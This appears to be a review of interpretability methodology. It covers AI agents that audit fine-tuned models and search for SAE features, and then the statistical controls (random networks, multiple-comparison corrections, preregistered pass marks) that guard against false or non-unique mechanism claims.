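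An agent built on GPT-5 received these results for 33 fine-tuned models and could then question each model and the original it was fine-tuned from. With five questions, it identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only send prompts did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. On finer details, the first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the prompt-only agent.

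The agent still identified 82% when it had the activation results but asked no questions. Most of its advantage therefore came from the evidence people had prepared, not from the experiments it chose. This fits the FIND results, where ten examples helped more with concepts than free exploration did. It may also partly explain why Haklay's agent gained so little from its thousands of tool calls.

The method works this well because the training was narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one unrelated text for every training text, no agent reached an average grade above 2. The mixing also weakened what some models learned, but not enough to explain the whole drop. Ordinary chat training left few or no readable traces, so the 91% is a poor guide to how well an agent would audit a commercial model.

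Agents can also start from an attribution graph. Those in *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, answer questions by following the graph's connections. They did at least as well as specialised methods that don't use the graph at detecting when a classifier relied on irrelevant features, and at discovering a word that a model had learned not to reveal.

### Agents that misread their results

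Newer models are better at this work but repeat some of GPT-4's mistakes. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents in September 2026, including ones built on Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to find which of the 131,072 SAE features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT best represents a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing. The agents wrote their own test texts and decided how many to use and when to stop. People chose the concepts and the layers, and decided how to score the answers.

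The scoring compares each choice with a feature that experts had selected. One part measures how highly the feature ranks among all features on relevant texts. Another measures how well it separates those texts from similar but irrelevant ones, such as an English text about Portuguese. The third tests steering, with a random direction of the same length as a control:

steering score = 100 × (rating with the feature − higher of the two control ratings) / 4

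The two controls are no steering and steering along the random direction. Ratings run from 0 to 4. If steering raises the rating from 0.5 to 2.5, the score is 50.

| | Best agent | Expert's features |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of relevant texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

Agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond to a concept, but much worse at finding features that make the model express it. This is partly because the interface showed them activations but didn't let them try steering, so they had to infer a feature's effects from these alone. Giving agents a steering tool might close some of the gap.

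Other errors were the agents' own. Claude Opus 5 sensibly tested a candidate feature for Portuguese with the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature activated more strongly on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81), but the agent submitted it anyway. GLM-5.2 wrote a good control for a feature about clinical symptoms, a medical history with no symptoms in it. The feature responded strongly, with an activation of 70, but the agent dismissed this as negligible in its report. On another task, however, Opus 5 found a feature that responded to sentences about cats, tested it on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", and correctly rejected it as a detector of the letters "cat".

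More testing did not guarantee a better result. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote about twice as many texts as Kimi K3 and tested twice as many features, but finished sixth while Kimi came first. Agents with similar scores could also search differently. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the expert's feature about equally often and scored almost the same overall (65.4 and 65.0). But according to the search records, Opus repeatedly wrote new texts to test that feature before accepting or rejecting it, while Sonnet often saw it in the first list of results and passed over it without testing it.

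## Controls against false and non-unique mechanisms

An agent or a person can read every result correctly and still report a mechanism that the model doesn't have. Neuroscientists learned how easily this happens partly by running their standard analyses on a computer chip and a dead fish, two subjects they already understood.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from the silicon to the instructions it runs. Using a simulation, they could observe every connection and the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

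"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors belong to simple parts, such as adders, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because removing it stopped only Donkey Kong.

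Tuning curves were misleading too. A few transistors switched on much more often when the last pixel drawn had a certain brightness. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they plotted was directly involved in setting the brightness, and suspected the pattern came from differences between stages of the game.

Some analyses recovered part of how the chip works. Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another, correctly showed that the chip's registers influence its accumulator, but it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip ran the game Pitfall. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But no analysis revealed the hierarchy that engineering students learn, in which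 transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of the unit that does arithmetic.

Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from the lesions if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of running a whole game. Researchers come closer to isolating a single operation when they compare prompts that differ in one word. Even so, the study is strong evidence that complete, noiseless data and precise lesions are not enough, because a part's effect on a behaviour doesn't show what it computes.

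### Brain activity in a dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, 2009). They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest at 8,064 points, called voxels. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large when there is no real effect, was below 0.001. Sixteen voxels passed, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

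At this threshold, 8,064 tests produce about eight false positives on average. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false positives tend to cluster, which makes them look more convincing. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a much looser threshold. Bennett and colleagues checked 260 brain-imaging studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 and found that 67 had not made this correction.

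### Explanations of untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) looks for the same kind of error in studies of neural networks. In place of the salmon, it uses a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism that a method finds in it must be false.

The first example uses BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at a threshold of p < 0.05. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance, and correction won't remove that result because the effect is real. Random layers scramble the vectors for words without erasing them, so a word like "terrible" still affects the activations in a way the probe can learn to recognise.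 It would be wrong to conclude from the probe's accuracy that the network had worked out the sentiment.

To avoid this mistake, researchers can run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies,

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

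Some familiar results became much weaker when compared with results from 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for sentiment did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they didn't do significantly better than on the random copies at any layer. This doesn't prove that BERT computes nothing about sentiment, and the trained model's advantage over the copies grew in later layers. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained BERT than on the copies only in the middle layers.

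A third test used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained word vectors, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers increased it slightly. Most of what the probe found was therefore already in the word vectors.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. A question q might be "What will the model output if this head is set to zero?" The error of an explanation e is then

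L(e) = average over q of D(the model's answer, the answer e predicts)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The researchers would report this error with its uncertainty, and name the alternatives they had ruled out. They could still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, but readers would be able to see that choice. The proposal exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

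### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 features, then used the labels to tell correctly highlighted tokens from incorrectly highlighted ones. In the largest model, the scores on this task for trained and random weights overlapped.

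The scores do carry some information, because they fell almost to chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Evidently, an untrained network can score well as long as its inputs are consistent. For example, "cat" always enters a random network as the same vector, so an SAE can find a feature for "cat", and that feature is easy to label.

Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In random models, features responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas in trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as more abstract features would be expected to. The scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small. Earlier studies had found clear differences between trained and random models in one-layer transformers and in models trained on chess. The results therefore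 show that a high average score is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, but they don't show that the features of trained models are illusory.

### Eighty-five circuits in one tiny network

Random networks can expose a false mechanism, but they don't help when several mechanisms fit a trained network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms do this. One checks that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and accepts either.

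Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then interpreted them, as most circuit studies do. They found 85 circuits in the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's activations were consistent with an average of 536 ways to assign logic gates to its neurons, for a total of more than 45,000 across all the circuits. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and using interchange interventions to look for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

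The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but no network in the size experiment had only one interpretation. Choosing the smallest circuit did not identify a unique explanation either.

Statisticians call a problem like this non-identifiable, because more than one answer fits the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two units, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only one of the units reproduces the behaviour, as with the backup routes that ACDC misses. Someone who prefers the smallest circuit will therefore reject the full one, which is the correct description.

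Researchers can rule out both circuits by keeping the input at 0 and setting A and B to 1 in separate tests. When A is set to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

### Alternative circuits in language models

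Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks differ greatly from language models, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues mathematically that the problem should persist in large models. A large model has so many possible circuits that some will produce nearly the same output while having few connections in common. The small differences in output won't change the model's answer if that answer scores well above the alternatives.

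Yavuz tested this with riddles that require two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. In three small models, he chose 12 neurons for each riddle and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" For 28 riddles, this made the model rank the intermediate answer (such as "Simba") above the final one (such as "Scar"). He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* riddle, replacing four neurons was enough to reverse the ranking in Qwen3-1.7B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each reversed the ranking.

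Such alternatives occurred in 4 of the 13 cases where the model was confident and in 13 of the 15 where it was less sure. Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs testing on new riddles.

Two different circuits may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model should, for example, continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were. Circuits found with rare tokens had different connections from those found with common tokens, but each group also worked on the other's inputs. Even repeated searches with equally common tokens returned different circuits.

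A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and showed that their tests detected the difference.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore can't tell whether two mechanisms differ by comparing their circuit diagrams. They have to run each circuit on the inputs used to find the other.

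### Is one good explanation enough?

One reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it helps people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

The reply is right for some purposes. In the example with units A and B, someone who knows only about A will correctly predict the output for every ordinary input. But if she tries to stop the network from outputting 1 by removing A, the output won't change. An incomplete explanation is therefore often good enough for prediction, but riskier for removing a dangerous behaviour or guaranteeing that it can't occur. Even a practical explanation needs a control, since steering a model with a labelled feature is of little interest if a random direction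 works just as well.

### Choosing a control

Each control rules out a particular alternative explanation, so a researcher usually needs more than one.

| Control | Alternative it tests |
|---|---|
| Ablate random units, matched in number and layer | Any damage of this size would have the same effect |
| Give the chosen units their activations from an unrelated prompt | Any disturbance of these units would have the same effect |
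| Steer along a random direction typical of the model's activations | Any push of this size would have the same effect |
| Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole fitting procedure | The procedure finds an effect in any data |
| Randomise the layers but keep the word vectors | The information was already in the words |
| Randomise all the weights | The result doesn't depend on training |

Random units are the most common control, but researchers often use too few sets. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages over ten random sets of components and calls comparison with random ablations common practice. Averaging gives a steadier baseline than a single draw, but by the formula above, ten sets can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 sets.

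Yavuz's riddle experiments show why patching random units is not a sufficient control. Patching 12 random neurons never reversed a model's preference. But when he replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from an unrelated riddle, the model's preference for the right answer typically fell by 85% to 92%. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing these neurons, whichever riddle the new activations came from.

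*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two controls that can give different results: a direction fitted to shuffled labels, and a random direction with the typical statistics of the model's activations. If the shuffled-label direction works as well as the real one, the fitting procedure is at fault. If the random direction works as well, the model is sensitive to almost any change in its activations at that point.

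### Ten thousand units

A search through a model involves many more tests than the salmon scan did. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 units for a response to legal language, at a threshold of 5%. If none of the units has a real connection to legal language, she should still expect 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 to pass. Their top-activating examples may look convincing, because she will be looking for legal language in them.

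Suppose instead that 100 of the units respond to legal language and the test detects 80 of them. Of the other 9,900, about 495 pass by chance. About 575 units then pass the test, and only 14% of them respond to legal language.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5% but misses many effects that are real but weak. A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. At a threshold of 0.0003, chance alone would produce about 3 passes in 10,000 tests, so if 60 units pass, about 5% of them are probably false.

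Randomised networks need a different correction, because reaching a p-value of 0.000005 would take about 200,000 of them. The researcher can record the highest score of any unit in each of 100 random networks. A unit in the trained network passes if it scores higher than at least 96 of these 100 values. Using the highest score from each network corrects for testing all 10,000 units.

Held-out prompts also help. If the researcher retests her 575 units on new prompts at the same 5% threshold, about 25 of the 495 false ones and 64 of the 80 real ones will pass, so 72% of the remaining units are real. New prompts also give a fairer estimate of each effect's strength. She selected units for their high scores, and some scored high partly by luck, so their average score will fall on retesting. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) notes that with n examples, a feature unrelated to a label typically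 has a correlation of about 1/√n with it. With 100 examples that is only 0.1, but the best of 10,000 unrelated features will reach nearly 0.4.

The new prompts must also be of a different kind, or a unit that detects the numbered clauses in contracts will pass both times.

Strict corrections can also hide real effects. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) describe a brain scan in which only one region, on the right side, passed the corrected threshold. When they displayed the weaker results faintly instead of hiding them, the activity looked much more symmetrical. Interpretability researchers could likewise publish the scores of all 10,000 units and mark the ones that passed, since a unit that just missed the threshold may still be part of the mechanism.

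### When an AI system runs the search

Automation makes it easier to test more hypotheses, and so to accept more false ones. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) had an AI system investigate two models trained on gene activity in single cells. In each round, one part of the system wrote and ran experiments, and another read all the earlier results and proposed two to four new hypotheses. The system tested 141 hypotheses in 52 rounds and recorded both failures and successes.

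About 27 hypotheses succeeded against their main control. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about seven successes in 141 independent tests, so some of the results were probably real, but a reader couldn't tell which. Fewer than 15 passed the strictest check, which compared each result with the toughest of several controls.

Whether a finding is significant can depend on the control. In one of the models, the system reported that genes formed loops in activation space. The loops were significant in at least 11 of 12 layers in every tissue when the system compared them with data whose features it had shuffled. It then used a control that rewired the links between neighbouring genes but kept each gene's number of links, and none of 24 tests was significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours and are not a more general property of the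 space.

The number of hypotheses also understates how much such a system has searched. A system that reads its results before choosing the next test can adapt to quirks of the data, even if every test is fair. Kendiukhov partly guarded against this by splitting the genes into separate groups for fitting and testing, and by keeping one lung dataset out of all tuning. A stricter design would withhold a final dataset until the system has submitted its conclusions. The log should also include abandoned hypotheses and alternative analyses, since the correction depends on how many there were.

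### Setting the pass mark first

A researcher who sees the results before deciding what counts as success can nearly always find a version of the claim that passes. If intervening on a supposed "Texas" neuron doesn't change the answer from Austin, she can say that the neuron represents the South, or that it only contributes to the answer. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that researchers can't weaken a failed claim without saying so. It reports that three of its most useful results came from failures to reach these marks. In one of these failures, attribution patching gave estimates that ran opposite to the measured effects late in training.

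For the "Texas" neuron, a suitable prediction might be that suppressing it will make the model name the capital of another state on at least 60% of 50 new questions, and that suppressing matched random neurons will do so on fewer than 5%. An automated system can save this prediction with a time stamp before it runs the experiment. The questions should also be new to the system, since agents can memorise published circuits.

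### Experiments that separate rival accounts

A prediction made in advance is still weak evidence if every plausible account makes the same one. Hu and colleagues set out six principles for getting from results to a mechanism, numbered from 0 to 5:

- **0:** What researchers observe depends on how they measure it.
- **1:** The choice to explain a behaviour by neurons, features or circuits is itself a hypothesis.
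- **2:** A model may represent information without using it.
- **3:** Showing that a component matters doesn't show what it does.
- **4:** Knowing what each component does doesn't show how the components depend on one another.
- **5:** Researchers should check what stays the same across conditions and training runs, then reconsider what they chose to study.

The transistor lesions did not fully satisfy principle 3, since they showed which transistors mattered but not what those transistors did. Hu and colleagues illustrate principle 4 with a mouse experiment from *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016). While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neural activity in the premotor cortex on both sides of its brain predicts the movement. Each side might maintain the plan alone, each might need the other, or each might hold a copy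 that can restore the other's. Recordings of normal activity would look much the same in all three cases.

Li and colleagues used light to silence one side briefly, then both sides. They also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. The table shows what each account predicts. It also includes a fourth possibility, that another brain area holds a copy of the plan and can restore it on both sides.

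| Account | One side silenced | Both sides silenced | One side silenced after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side works alone | That side loses the plan | Both lose it | That side loses it |
| Each side needs the other | Both lose the plan | Both lose it | Both lose it |
| Two linked copies | That side recovers | Both lose it | That side loses it |
| Another area restores the plan | That side recovers | Both recover | That side recovers |
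| **Observed** | **That side recovered** | **Neither recovered** | **That side did not recover** |

Silencing one side rules out the first two accounts, and silencing both makes the fourth unlikely. The result after the cut supports the idea that the undisturbed side restores the plan through the connection. The BRAIN Initiative, a US research programme, describes this result in its summary of the work. Li and colleagues also found that each side could maintain the plan by itself after the cut, so the two copies are independent as well as linked.

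Researchers could run similar experiments on two attention heads, A and a later head B, that both seem to supply a name. They would ablate A and check whether the name still appears in the residual stream after B, then ablate both heads and check again. If the name survives the first ablation but not the second, B can supply it without A. To find out whether B normally does so or only takes over when A fails, as in self-repair, they would ablate A again but keep the signal from A to B at its usual value. If the name still appears, B normally supplies it, and if it disappears, B supplies it only when A's signal is missing.
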